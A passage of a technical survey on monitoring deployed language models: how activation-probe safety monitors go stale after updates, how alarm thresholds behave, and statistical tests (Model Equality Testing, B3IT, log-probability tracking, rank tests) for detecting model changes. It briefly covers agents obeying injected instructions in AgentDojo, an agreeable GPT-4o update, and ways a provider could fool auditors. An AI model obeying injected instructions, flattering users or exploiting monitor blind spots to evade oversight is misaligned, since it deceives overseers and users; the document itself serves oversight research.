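Retraining a probe doesn't always restore its full performance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model was rewarded for good results on coding tasks. A frozen probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe retrained at each stage fell to 0.792, so retraining prevented only about half of the loss.

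Realignment requires activations from the old model, so the owner has to save them before the update or keep the old model available. A repair also changes the control, so if the owner repairs a probe a week after an update, an outsider may see two steps in the firing rate, neither caused by users.

An owner can also reset the threshold so that 1% of harmless requests exceed it again. This fully corrects a uniform shift but does not help a probe that has lost accuracy. In the last row of the first table, the probe catches only 20% of harmful requests even though its false-alarm rate is already 1%, so resetting the threshold would change nothing. A firing rate that returns to its old level after an update is therefore weak evidence that the probe works as well as before.

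### Probes that carry over to another model

Bakker and Louizos tried to avoid the problem by changing the probe's input. They chose a fixed set of 300 or 600 example prompts, called anchors, and recorded the model's activations on each. For a new prompt, they computed the angle between its activations and those of every anchor. The probe reads this list of angles instead of the activations. The list has the same length and order for every model, so a probe trained on one model can run on another.

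On average, probes moved to another model kept at least 85% of the margin by which their AUC exceeded chance. The AUC of a probe that detects unsafe conversations in one dataset fell from 0.949 to 0.864. The loss was larger at strict thresholds. In a related safety test, AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.890, and the share of targets caught at a 10% false-alarm rate fell from 99.5% to 76.0%.

Some transfers failed completely. A probe that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem had an AUC of only 0.524, close to chance, when transferred to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on that model reached 0.787, so its activations contained predictive information that the transferred probe did not detect.

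Anchors also reduced staleness after ordinary updates. Standard probes lost 0.048 to 0.098 of AUC, while anchored probes that combined several layers lost 0.001 to 0.042. A provider that used such probes might see steadier firing rates after an update, but Bakker and Louizos didn't test this directly. An outsider who sees only flags can't tell which kind of probe produced them.

### Flags that change without an update

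A probe can give different results on the same prompt even when nobody has changed the model, the probe or the threshold. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order often depends on the batch size, which is how many requests the server processes together. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different activations when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

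*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on three open models by varying the batch size and the numerical precision. Between runs, 0.076% of verdicts changed for probes that read only the prompt, compared with 2.8% by the twentieth token for probes that read the model's answer.

Most of those changes happened because the answer had changed. A tiny rounding difference can decide which of two almost equally likely words the model writes next, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word. When Khatri changed only the batch size at one common level of precision, the text of the two runs differed by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. The probes' verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the text differed and 0.15% where it matched.

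At the twentieth token, 6,671 verdicts switched one way and 6,813 the other, out of 488,070 comparisons. The overall share of positive verdicts therefore moved by only 0.03 percentage points, although 2.8% of verdicts had changed. Rounding is unlikely to explain a large step in a firing rate, but it can easily explain why individual prompts give different results in a replay. Running the stored prompts twice on the same version measures this background variation.

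Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam, with thresholds near the middle of the range. Khatri expects safety probes with strict thresholds to be more sensitive. The batches contained at most 16 requests, which is small for a commercial service. The model also always chose its most likely next word, and sampling would add more variation.

### Turning scores into alarms

An alarm rule turns the probe's score into the flag that an outsider sees. It specifies the threshold, how to combine several scores, and what counts as one case. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tests how well probes work with such a rule in place.

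One test used AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The probe predicted whether the agent would follow those instructions. The agent attempted each case ten times, and the rule raised an alarm if any score exceeded the threshold. One version of the probe had an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. Gao had decided in advance to require 40 such cases, so the test was two short.

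The probes also gave more false alarms than intended. Gao used one group of tasks to set thresholds for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, but on new tasks the rate was 18.7% for the main probe and 20.0% for a version that also used the text. Gao calculates that if the two groups of tasks were alike, a rate of at least 18.7% would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. The model, probe and threshold stayed the same, so the difference in tasks probably caused the higher rates.

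Combining several scores makes a shift more noticeable. Suppose a rule flags a task if any of its ten steps scores above the threshold, and the steps are independent. When the false-alarm rate per step rises from 1.0% to 2.1%, as in the earlier example, the share of harmless tasks flagged rises from 9.6% to 19.4%.

Setting a strict threshold also requires many harmless examples. Suppose an owner sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases and wants to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5%. The rate exceeds 5% if all m cases score below the true 95th percentile, which has probability 0.95ᵐ. This probability falls below 5% once m reaches 59. The same calculation gives 299 cases for a limit of 1% and about 6,000 for a limit of 0.05%.

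Another of Gao's tests had only 23 harmless cases. These were too few for the rule to set a threshold, so it never raised an alarm. An outsider who saw a firing rate of zero could have mistaken it for a sign that the system was safe.

### What an outsider can infer from the flags

If a probe's firing rate on a fixed prompt set jumps by more than the background variation, an outsider can infer that the model, the probe or the alarm rule has changed. The outsider can't tell from the size of the jump whether the model has become more dangerous, or from its direction whether the probe has become better or worse. Even if the rate stays the same, the probe may have lost much of its accuracy.

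An outsider can learn more by splitting the fixed set into prompts known to be harmful and prompts known to be harmless, then recording how often each kind sets off the probe. Under the normal distributions of the first example, these two rates give the separation between the groups:

separation = z(share of harmful prompts flagged) − z(share of harmless prompts flagged)

Here z(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. Before the update, the separation is 0.17 − (−2.33), or 2.5. After all the scores rise by 0.3, it is 0.47 − (−2.03), still 2.5. When only the harmful scores fall, it drops to 1.5. The outsider can therefore tell a shifted probe from a stale one without seeing any scores.

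With 500 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless ones, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.08, so a fall from 2.5 to 1.5 would be obvious. The method is less reliable if the scores aren't close to normally distributed. It also won't work for a probe that only passes requests to a second classifier, and sending hundreds of harmful prompts may break the provider's terms.

The owner could settle most of these questions with a few figures that reveal neither the prompts nor the model's internals:

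| Figure from the owner | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Share of the same stored harmless prompts above the threshold, before and after the update | Whether false alarms changed for reasons other than traffic |
| Share of the same stored harmful prompts above the threshold, before and after the update | Whether the probe now misses more |
| Dates of changes to the probe, the threshold and the alarm rule | Whether the owner changed the control itself |
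| AUC of the old probe and of a newly trained one, both on the updated model | Whether the probe is stale and retraining would help |

The first figure is the easiest to produce, since it requires only a count. Shire and Kim tested this count as a warning sign, and it flagged 93.6% of the cases they classed as damaged and correctly cleared 88.6% of the others. An auditor who could ask for only one more figure should choose the share of harmful prompts that the probe catches, because a probe can miss most of them while its false-alarm rate stays on target.

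## Testing the model with text outputs alone

A deployer who suspects that the model caused a change in the firing rate can test the model without involving the control. The test compares the model's answers to a fixed set of harmless prompts, which no control should block, from before and after the change. Because models sample their answers, even an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently, so the deployer has to compare how often the model gave each kind of answer in each period.

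The best-known early comparison is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several months apart. The models became better at some tasks and worse at others. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, credit the study with showing substantial shifts in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour.

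Later researchers changed the method. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) groups the 2023 study with audits that track scores on multiple-choice or short-answer questions at low temperature. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely one. Suppose an update lowers the probability of a model's most likely answer from 90% to 60%. At temperature zero the model gives that answer both before and after the update, so the audit finds no change, but users at ordinary settings get some other answer four times as often.

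Benchmark scores also require questions with checkable answers, but people often use models for dialogue, summaries and long pieces of code. Frequent benchmarking is expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports that one project ran a benchmark on five APIs every day and stopped after 40 days because of the cost. The newer methods compare the answers themselves, and most of them let the analyst choose a false-alarm rate in advance.

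### Comparing features of the text

The simplest approach is to reduce each answer to a number, such as its length, and compare the numbers. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) did this with word count, emotional tone, variety of vocabulary and about ten other features. They had five older OpenAI models write thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets. For each feature they ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two samples by the share of texts that fall below each possible value and finds the largest gap between those shares.

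One of the more useful features was perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, in this case the much older GPT-2. The largest gap between text-davinci-003 and its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was 36.5 percentage points, while two samples from the same model differed by at most 1.5 points. Other features, such as a readability score and the share of common verbs, did not distinguish some pairs of models.

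The test needs far more text when the new model writes only some of the answers, as in a gradual rollout. With 22,000 texts in each sample, a gap must exceed about 1.3 points to be significant at the 5% level. If the new model's share of the texts rises by 5 points between samples, the expected gap is 0.05 × 36.5, or 1.8 points, and Dima and colleagues detected changes of this size. They missed a 1-point rise, for which the expected gap is 0.4 points. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 points would take roughly 280,000 texts per sample.

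### Model Equality Testing

A single feature discards most of the text. Model Equality Testing uses every character of the answers, up to a maximum length, and works as follows:

1. Collect about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, from both the old and the new source.
2. Score how similar the answers to each prompt are, one pair at a time.
3. Combine the scores into a single distance between the two sources.
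4. Work out how large that distance would be by chance.

The second step uses a string kernel, a function that takes two pieces of text and returns a number for their similarity. The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which both texts have the same character. The third step computes the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = (average similarity of two old answers) + (average similarity of two new answers) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new answer)

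Suppose two March answers to the same prompt match at 30% of positions on average, two June answers match at 32%, and a March answer matches a June answer at 26%. The MMD is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.26, or 0.10. If nothing had changed, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

The last step is a permutation test. The deployer randomly splits the combined answers into two groups of the original sizes, recomputes the MMD, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the splits give an MMD at least as large as the original one, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

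This kernel is fast, but it can miss a change because it treats each position separately. Suppose one model answers "red cat" or "big dog" with equal probability, and another answers "red dog" or "big cat" with equal probability. At every position, each letter is as common in one model's answers as in the other's, so the MMD between them is zero. Kernels that compare all possible substrings don't have this weakness, but they take more computation and did worse with small samples.

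Gao and colleagues tested the method on open models that they had altered. The prompts were fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, and the answers were up to 50 tokens long. With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models (a watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text). A single audit would miss a typical change of this kind more than one time in five.

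After Llama-3 8B was fine-tuned with one pass through 1,000 examples of code, the test detected the change more than half the time, although the test prompts had nothing to do with code. A deployer's harmless prompts may therefore reveal an update that the provider aimed at some other subject.

The commercial audit covered 31 endpoints where nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could compare each endpoint with a copy they ran themselves. They repeated each test ten times at the 1% significance level and failed an endpoint if at least half of the repeats found a difference. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. The answers from one Perplexity endpoint differed from those of Meta's Llama-3 8B about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers did.

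Coding and general instruction prompts exposed more differences than the Wikipedia fragments did, so a deployer should probably include prompts from its own field. Even on the most expensive endpoint, a test with one set of prompts cost only between $0.14 and $0.93.

All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, and states that no provider heard about the work before publication. The results are also two years old and cover one summer. To test for drift, a deployer would use its own stored answers from an earlier month as the reference instead of Meta's weights.

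### Stability Monitor

Model Equality Testing makes a single comparison. Stability Monitor, from the company Project VAIL, repeats a similar comparison every few hours and adds up the evidence. Leshin and colleagues, most of whom work at Project VAIL, describe the steps.

The system first takes a baseline fingerprint by sending 800 short requests, several for each prompt in a fixed set. It turns every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts tend to have similar lists. Each answer is then a point in space, and the system measures how far apart the old and new points are with the energy distance:

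energy distance = 2 × (average distance between an old and a new answer) − (average distance between two old answers) − (average distance between two new answers)

If these averages are 1.10, 0.90 and 0.94, the energy distance is 2.20 − 1.84, or 0.36. The formula has the same structure as the MMD, with distances in place of similarities. The system sums the energy distances over all prompts and uses a permutation test to find the total's p-value, the probability of a total at least as large if nothing had changed.

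Comparing each new fingerprint with the same baseline gives another p-value. The system uses e-values to combine these p-values into a running total, as in the anytime-valid tests described earlier. When the total crosses a threshold, the system records a change event and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

The researchers tested this on models that they hosted themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour and making one change without telling the system:

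| Change | Example | Fingerprints until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Numerical precision | 16-bit to 8-bit | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

The system recorded exactly one event for each change, with no false alarms before or after. No single fingerprint was enough to detect the small change in temperature, so the system detected it by accumulating evidence from 18 fingerprints, which took 14,400 requests.

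On live endpoints, results differed greatly between providers of the same model. In November 2025, Stability Monitor recorded no changes in Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct at Moonshot, the company that made it, but at DeepInfra, another provider, nearly every fingerprint triggered a change event. DeepInfra probably did not replace the model every few hours. Leshin and colleagues point out that a provider may spread requests over machines with different hardware and software, which makes an endpoint constantly unstable. One more change event at such an endpoint is almost no evidence of an update.

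The paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate, and its five experiments are too few to estimate one. Because all comparisons within a stable period use the same baseline fingerprint, one unusual baseline could make many later p-values low together. A deployer could check for this by taking two baselines on the same day and seeing whether both lead to the same alarms.

### Why border inputs are so sensitive

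Both of these methods use ordinary prompts, whose answers may barely change after a small update. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which instead searches for prompts whose answers an update is very likely to change. It uses only the first token of each answer.

Before choosing a token, a model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If zᵢ is the score of token i and τ is the temperature, the probability of choosing token i is:

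pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

A border input is a prompt on which two or more tokens are tied or nearly tied for the highest score. Suppose an update raises one of two tied scores by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take hundreds of thousands of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, dividing the scores by the temperature turns the 0.01 difference into 10, and the probability rises from 50% to 99.995%, which a handful of requests would detect.

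On an ordinary prompt, lowering the temperature instead makes the update harder to detect. If the update reduces the leading token's advantage from 2 points to 1.99, then at a temperature of 0.001 the model chooses that token practically every time both before and after the update, so the outputs look the same.

The paper's central theorem makes this precise. It uses a signal-to-noise ratio, which determines how well the best possible test can detect a small change:

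SNR²(h) = (1/τ²) × hᵀ Jᵀ Σ(p) J h

Here h is the direction in which the update moves the model's weights, and J describes how much each score responds to each weight, so Jh is the movement of the scores. Σ(p) is the covariance matrix of the sampled token. Everything after 1/τ² is therefore the variance of the score movements among the tokens that the model might choose. If k is the number of tokens tied for the highest score, then as τ approaches zero:

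- if k = 1, SNR²(h) approaches 0
- if k ≥ 2, SNR²(h) approaches infinity, unless the update moves all the tied scores by the same amount

The paper calls this a phase transition because, as τ falls toward zero, the SNR grows without limit if the top tokens are tied and falls to zero if they are not. Suppose there are two tokens, and the update changes the gap between their scores at rate d. The variance is then p(1 − p)d², where p is the probability of one of them, and SNR² is this variance divided by τ². In a tie, p stays at one half, so SNR² = d²/(4τ²), which grows as τ falls. If one token leads by a gap Δ, the probability of the other is about exp(−Δ/τ), which shrinks much faster than τ², so the ratio falls to zero.

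Exact ties are common in practice, although in theory they should almost never happen. The paper attributes them to rounding and to small run-to-run variations in the calculation. The outputs for border inputs at temperature zero therefore depend partly on the server, and a change in how the server rounds numbers could look like a change in the model.

Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* reports that as the temperature approaches zero, the number of requests needed to find a border input approaches a limit, but at exactly zero the number differs from that limit for unexplained reasons. A deployer should therefore use the same temperature in every period, even if two settings seem equivalent.

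### Finding border inputs and watching them

The search for border inputs requires no knowledge of the model. B3IT sends very short prompts, usually a single token long, three times each at the lowest temperature, and keeps every prompt that produces more than one first token. A prompt evenly split between two first tokens gives the same one all three times with probability 2 × (1/2)³, so the search misses a quarter of such prompts. This matters little because there are thousands of candidates. A fourth request per prompt would be worthwhile only if more than 75% of candidates were border inputs.

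B3IT then sends each selected prompt 50 times to record how often each token appears. To check for a change later, it sends the prompts again and compares the frequencies.

Suppose a border input has two equally likely first tokens, "Yes" and "No", and the deployer later sends it ten times. If the model hasn't changed, the probability of ten "Yes" answers is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Ten "No" answers would be equally likely and equally suspicious, so the probability of ten identical answers is 1 in 512. If an update has made one of the two tokens certain, all ten answers will be identical.

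One in 512 seems convincing for a single test, but monitoring involves many. The Bonferroni correction gives the number of identical answers that would keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%:

| Monitoring plan | Number of tests | Expected false alarms with ten answers each | Identical answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, once | 1 | 0.002 | 6 |
| 50 prompts, once | 50 | 0.1 | 11 |
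| Five prompts on 53 endpoints, daily for 23 days | 6,095 | 12 | 18 |
| Five prompts on one endpoint, hourly for a year | 43,800 | 86 | 21 |

Each additional answer halves the probability of a coincidence, so even the largest plan needs only about twice as many answers per prompt as the original ten. But a real prompt may not be evenly split. If one token appears 80% of the time, ten identical answers occur by chance 11% of the time, so the deployer needs the reference sample to choose the threshold.

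The same figure shows that if an update breaks a tie only partly, moving the split from 50/50 to 80/20, ten identical answers will appear in only 11% of checks. Comparing frequencies would detect this change sooner than a rule that requires one token to disappear.

### B3IT on commercial endpoints

The researchers looked for border inputs on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 78% after trying 2,000 and including endpoints whose models have to reason before answering. Two of Amazon's endpoints hid the reasoning, so the first token wasn't visible. The search excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, which ruled out most flagship models.

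An earlier search of 93 endpoints, including a few expensive ones, found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own endpoint but none for the same model on Amazon's after almost 15,000 requests. Whether the method works can therefore depend on the provider as much as on the model.

The researchers monitored 53 endpoints from this earlier set for 23 days. Once a day, they sent each endpoint up to five border inputs, three times each. An input that is equally likely to give either of two answers will give three identical answers a quarter of the time, so one day's result is weak evidence of a change. They averaged the difference in frequencies over the inputs, and counted a change only if this average stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least as long.

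By this standard, eight endpoints changed. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes. In January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Two other changes, both on endpoints for DeepSeek-V3-0324, may reflect a similar replacement. The remaining five have no outside confirmation, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

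After a change, the deployer usually has to search for border inputs again. If an input was a border input on one endpoint, its odds of being one on another endpoint were 2.4 times as high when both endpoints served the same model, but only 1.07 times as high when they served different models. Stability Monitor doesn't need a new search because it uses the same prompts for every endpoint.

### Cost, sensitivity and false alarms

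| Method | Answers per check | Evidence of sensitivity | False alarms | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature comparison | Up to 22,000 texts | Detected a rise of 4 to 5 points in a new model's share, missed 1 point | Analyst sets the rate | None given |
| Model Equality Testing | 200 to 250, of up to 250 tokens | 77% median power against quantization and watermarks | Analyst sets the rate | Under $1 per test |
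| Stability Monitor | 800, of a few tokens | Four of five changes found at once, the fifth after 18 checks | No rate given | None given |
| B3IT | 15, of one token | AUC of 0.90 on altered small models | No rate given for live endpoints | $0.52 a year for hourly checks |

The claim that B3IT is 30 times cheaper comes from a laboratory comparison on nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers altered the models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise, and estimated the cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. At $2.20 a year, B3IT distinguished changed models from unchanged ones with an AUC of 0.90. A version of Model Equality Testing adapted to temperature zero reached 0.88 at $67 a year, but only 0.61 at about $2.20.

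B3IT's advantage is probably real, because it needs so few tokens, but its own developers ran the comparison and adapted the rival method. B3IT had an AUC of 0.87 even for models fine-tuned for a single step, a smaller change than almost any update a provider would make on purpose. A deployer who wants to detect only large updates may not need this sensitivity.

An AUC of 0.90 also leaves many errors. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms would detect only about 30% of changes on any one check, and hourly checks would still produce about 88 false alarms a year. Combining evidence across checks, as Stability Monitor does, would detect more changes and produce fewer false alarms.

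All of these methods are less sensitive when only some requests go to a new model. The MMD is a squared distance, so if the new model answers a share ρ of requests, the MMD is ρ² times as large as it would be after a full replacement. When ρ is 10%, the MMD is a hundredth as large, and the deployer needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the change. The energy distance scales the same way.

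Detecting drift becomes even harder if the deployer wants to ignore harmless differences in how providers run a model. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested this by raising the alarm threshold until ordinary variations in temperature, hidden system prompts and settings that discourage repetition no longer set off the alarm. An adapted version of Model Equality Testing then had zero power to detect an endpoint that answered 10% of 200 requests with a different model. In a further test, closer to the original design, it still had zero power at 25%.

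The researchers who reported this result also developed a competing method, which requires a local copy of the model's weights, but the trade-off exists regardless of who measured it. A test that flags any change will also flag maintenance, and making it less sensitive to avoid those alarms can cause it to miss a partial replacement.

### What could have caused the difference

A significant difference in the text shows that something between the prompt and the answer has changed. It might be the model's weights, as when Together AI redirected requests to a different model. But other parts of the deployed system can produce the same result:

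- **System prompt.** In three incidents in 2025, xAI's Grok ran with altered system prompts after bad updates or unauthorised changes by employees.
- **Serving software.** Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. They went unnoticed for weeks.
- **Hardware.** In December 2025, Stability Monitor detected a change in a model served by Parasail. The company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

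Text alone usually can't distinguish these causes. Comparing several providers of the same open model can narrow them down, since a change at only one provider suggests that the cause is how that provider runs the model. If a model has only one provider, the deployer depends on the provider's changelogs and answers to the deployer's questions.

Such changes are also routine. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examined 69,600 of the system fingerprints that OpenAI attaches to responses, for six model names over two months. None of the names, including the dated ones, kept a fingerprint stable enough to identify one configuration. If the configuration changes this often, a text change in the same week as a jump in the firing rate is only weak evidence that one caused the other.

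Providers may also serve different configurations to different customers, so an auditor's account may not receive the system that the public uses. Ristea and Mavroudis list staged rollouts, regional versions and account-specific policies as examples. A dishonest provider could tune an updated system to give the old answers to the prompts it expects auditors to send. Keeping the prompts private and adding new ones regularly would make this harder, though single-token prompts sent every hour are easy to recognise.

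None of these tests measures whether a change is harmful. When Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between endpoints with the difference in their scores on coding problems, the correlation was only moderate (R² = 0.39). Some pairs of endpoints gave very different answers but had similar scores, often because both were wrong in different ways. A small difference in the text can also matter a lot if it occurs on the few prompts that the model used to refuse and now answers.

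In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout. A daily text test might have detected the update, but it would have shown only that the answers had changed. Someone would still have had to read them to find out that they were worse. A deployer that finds a difference should therefore compare its stored answers with new ones on the tasks it cares about, which is close to what the 2023 study did. If it is concerned about a control that fires on attack code, those tasks should include security questions, because harmless prompts can't show whether the model has become more willing to write such code.

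## Testing with token probabilities or a reference model

Tests that use only text have to estimate a model's probabilities by collecting many answers. Some endpoints return the probabilities themselves, which makes small changes much easier to detect. If the developer has published the model's weights, an auditor can also run a trusted local copy (a reference model) and compare the endpoint with it.

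### Log-probability tracking

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token. A probability of 50% becomes −0.69, and 1% becomes −4.61. Endpoints that support log-probabilities typically return them for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position.

Like probe scores, log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests because of rounding and differences between machines, so a difference doesn't always mean the model has changed. For example, GPT-4.1's log-probabilities for the one-letter prompt "x" fluctuated around their averages over two weeks.

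*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that allows for this variation:

1. Send "x" several times in each period, and save the log-probabilities for the first token of the answer.
2. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest value in that list, since its true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's values within each period.
4. Find the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all n tokens.

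S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |old averageᵢ − new averageᵢ|

A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would explain. Here is an invented example with three tokens:

| Token | March average | June average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −0.70 | −0.66 | 0.04 |
| No | −0.92 | −0.97 | 0.05 |
| Maybe | −2.31 | −2.37 | 0.06 |

S is 0.05. If each value typically varies by 0.02 between requests, ten requests in each period would be enough to detect this change. A deployer who sees only the text would need about 9,500 answers in each period, because the share that begin with "Yes" would rise only from 49.7% to 51.7%.

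In tests on 290 altered versions of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, log-probability tracking detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning on a single conversation. It also detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights with an AUC of at least 0.9, while Model Equality Testing reached that level only when half the weights were removed. Across all the changes, the average AUC was 0.915 for log-probability tracking and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing.

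All of the methods were worse at detecting LoRA updates than full fine-tuning. In one of the models, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of full fine-tuning, so the number of steps is a poor guide to whether the test will detect an update.

At GPT-4.1 prices, checking log-probabilities with one request an hour costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing on the same schedule. The tests compared two sets of ten responses, so at this pace a deployer would need about ten hours after a change to collect a full new sample. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports that B3IT, which uses only text, is about as accurate as the log-probability method. The main advantages of log-probabilities are therefore that they cost less and don't require a search for border inputs.

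### Log-probabilities on live endpoints

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers hourly for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of the changes were on open-weight models. They asked some of the providers about the earlier changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said that it makes changes regularly.

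This count probably leaves out many small updates, because the researchers counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was far above its usual range for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that the average token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the live monitoring was much less sensitive than the laboratory test.

None of the 37 changes was on the 19 OpenAI endpoints, although Ristea and Mavroudis found that OpenAI's system fingerprints change often. Many of the changes behind those fingerprints may therefore have little effect on the model's output. When a firing rate jumps, an hourly series of log-probabilities could be a better guide than a fingerprint to whether the model changed. It can't distinguish new weights from new serving software.

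Only a minority of endpoints return the log-probabilities this method needs. In 2025, the researchers sent a request to all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. This is a share of endpoints, not traffic, so it doesn't show how many users could run the test.

The availability of log-probabilities also varies by provider. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists what eleven providers offered in March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20 log-probabilities per token, while Anthropic returned none.

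Providers can also make the test more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. This would raise the annual cost of hourly requests from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still cheap.

### Ranking answers against a reference model

Log-probability tracking compares an endpoint with its own past. A reference model makes it possible to test an endpoint without any earlier data from it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, do this with text answers:

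1. Send each of 100 ordinary prompts to the endpoint once.
2. Have the reference model answer each prompt 100 times with the same settings.
3. Score every answer by how unusual its tokens are to the reference model.
4. For each prompt, find the share of the 100 reference answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random.
5. Test whether these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

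The score in the third step is the log-rank. At each position, the reference model ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. The log-rank is the average of the natural logarithms of the ranks of the answer's tokens. If an answer has three tokens, ranked first, first and fourth, its log-rank is (0 + 0 + 1.39) / 3, or 0.46.

If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer comes from the same distribution as the 100 reference answers, so it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places when all the answers are ranked by score. Over many prompts, the shares should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the endpoint's model tends to produce tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability, most of the shares will be close to 1.

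The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the shares are from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Here n is the number of prompts and rᵢ is the ith smallest share. With four prompts, evenly spaced shares of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give the minimum value of 0.02. Shares of 0.60, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95 give 0.41. The auditor compares the result with the values that chance would produce if the models matched.

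Zhu and colleagues tested the method on small open models. They varied the share of requests sent to an altered model from 0% to 100% and averaged the test's power over that range. Since the false-alarm rate was 5%, a test that couldn't tell the models apart would score about 0.05.

| Alteration | Average power of the rank test | Average power of Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 4 bits | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
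| Quantization to 8 bits | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Hidden system prompt that encourages harmful answers | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

Neither test reliably detected 8-bit quantization. The comparison may understate how well Model Equality Testing works, because it limited both tests to 100 answers from the endpoint, while Gao and colleagues used 200 to 250 for their method.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced a model with an entirely different one, the rank test was also the most powerful of the three tests they compared. In another experiment, they fine-tuned two models on 500 examples of either harmful question answering or ordinary instructions. The rank test detected both kinds of training within the first of five passes through the data.

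Scores based on a reference model can ignore some trivial differences in formatting. On one Hugging Face endpoint, Model Equality Testing found a difference in every trial, while the rank test found one in 19% of trials. The endpoint was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. With the space restored, Model Equality Testing found a difference in 21% of trials.

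Because it sends each ordinary-looking prompt only once, the rank test is meant to remain valid even if a provider treats recognised tests differently.

An endpoint can differ from the reference model without having drifted, since the provider may have served a quantized version from the start. To show drift, a tester has to find that the endpoint matched the reference on one date and differed from it later, or that the way it differed changed between dates.

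The local copy can also help explain a change in the firing rate. If the endpoint matched the reference model in March, the copy can stand in for the retired March model in the two-by-two comparison. The deployer can run June prompts on the copy and score the answers with its own unchanged classifier, but can't recreate the provider's old control.

### Sharing the random seed

Both text comparisons have to allow for random sampling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this randomness. Its main method, Token-DiFR, relies on the fact that a starting number, called a seed, determines all the random numbers a computer generates from it.

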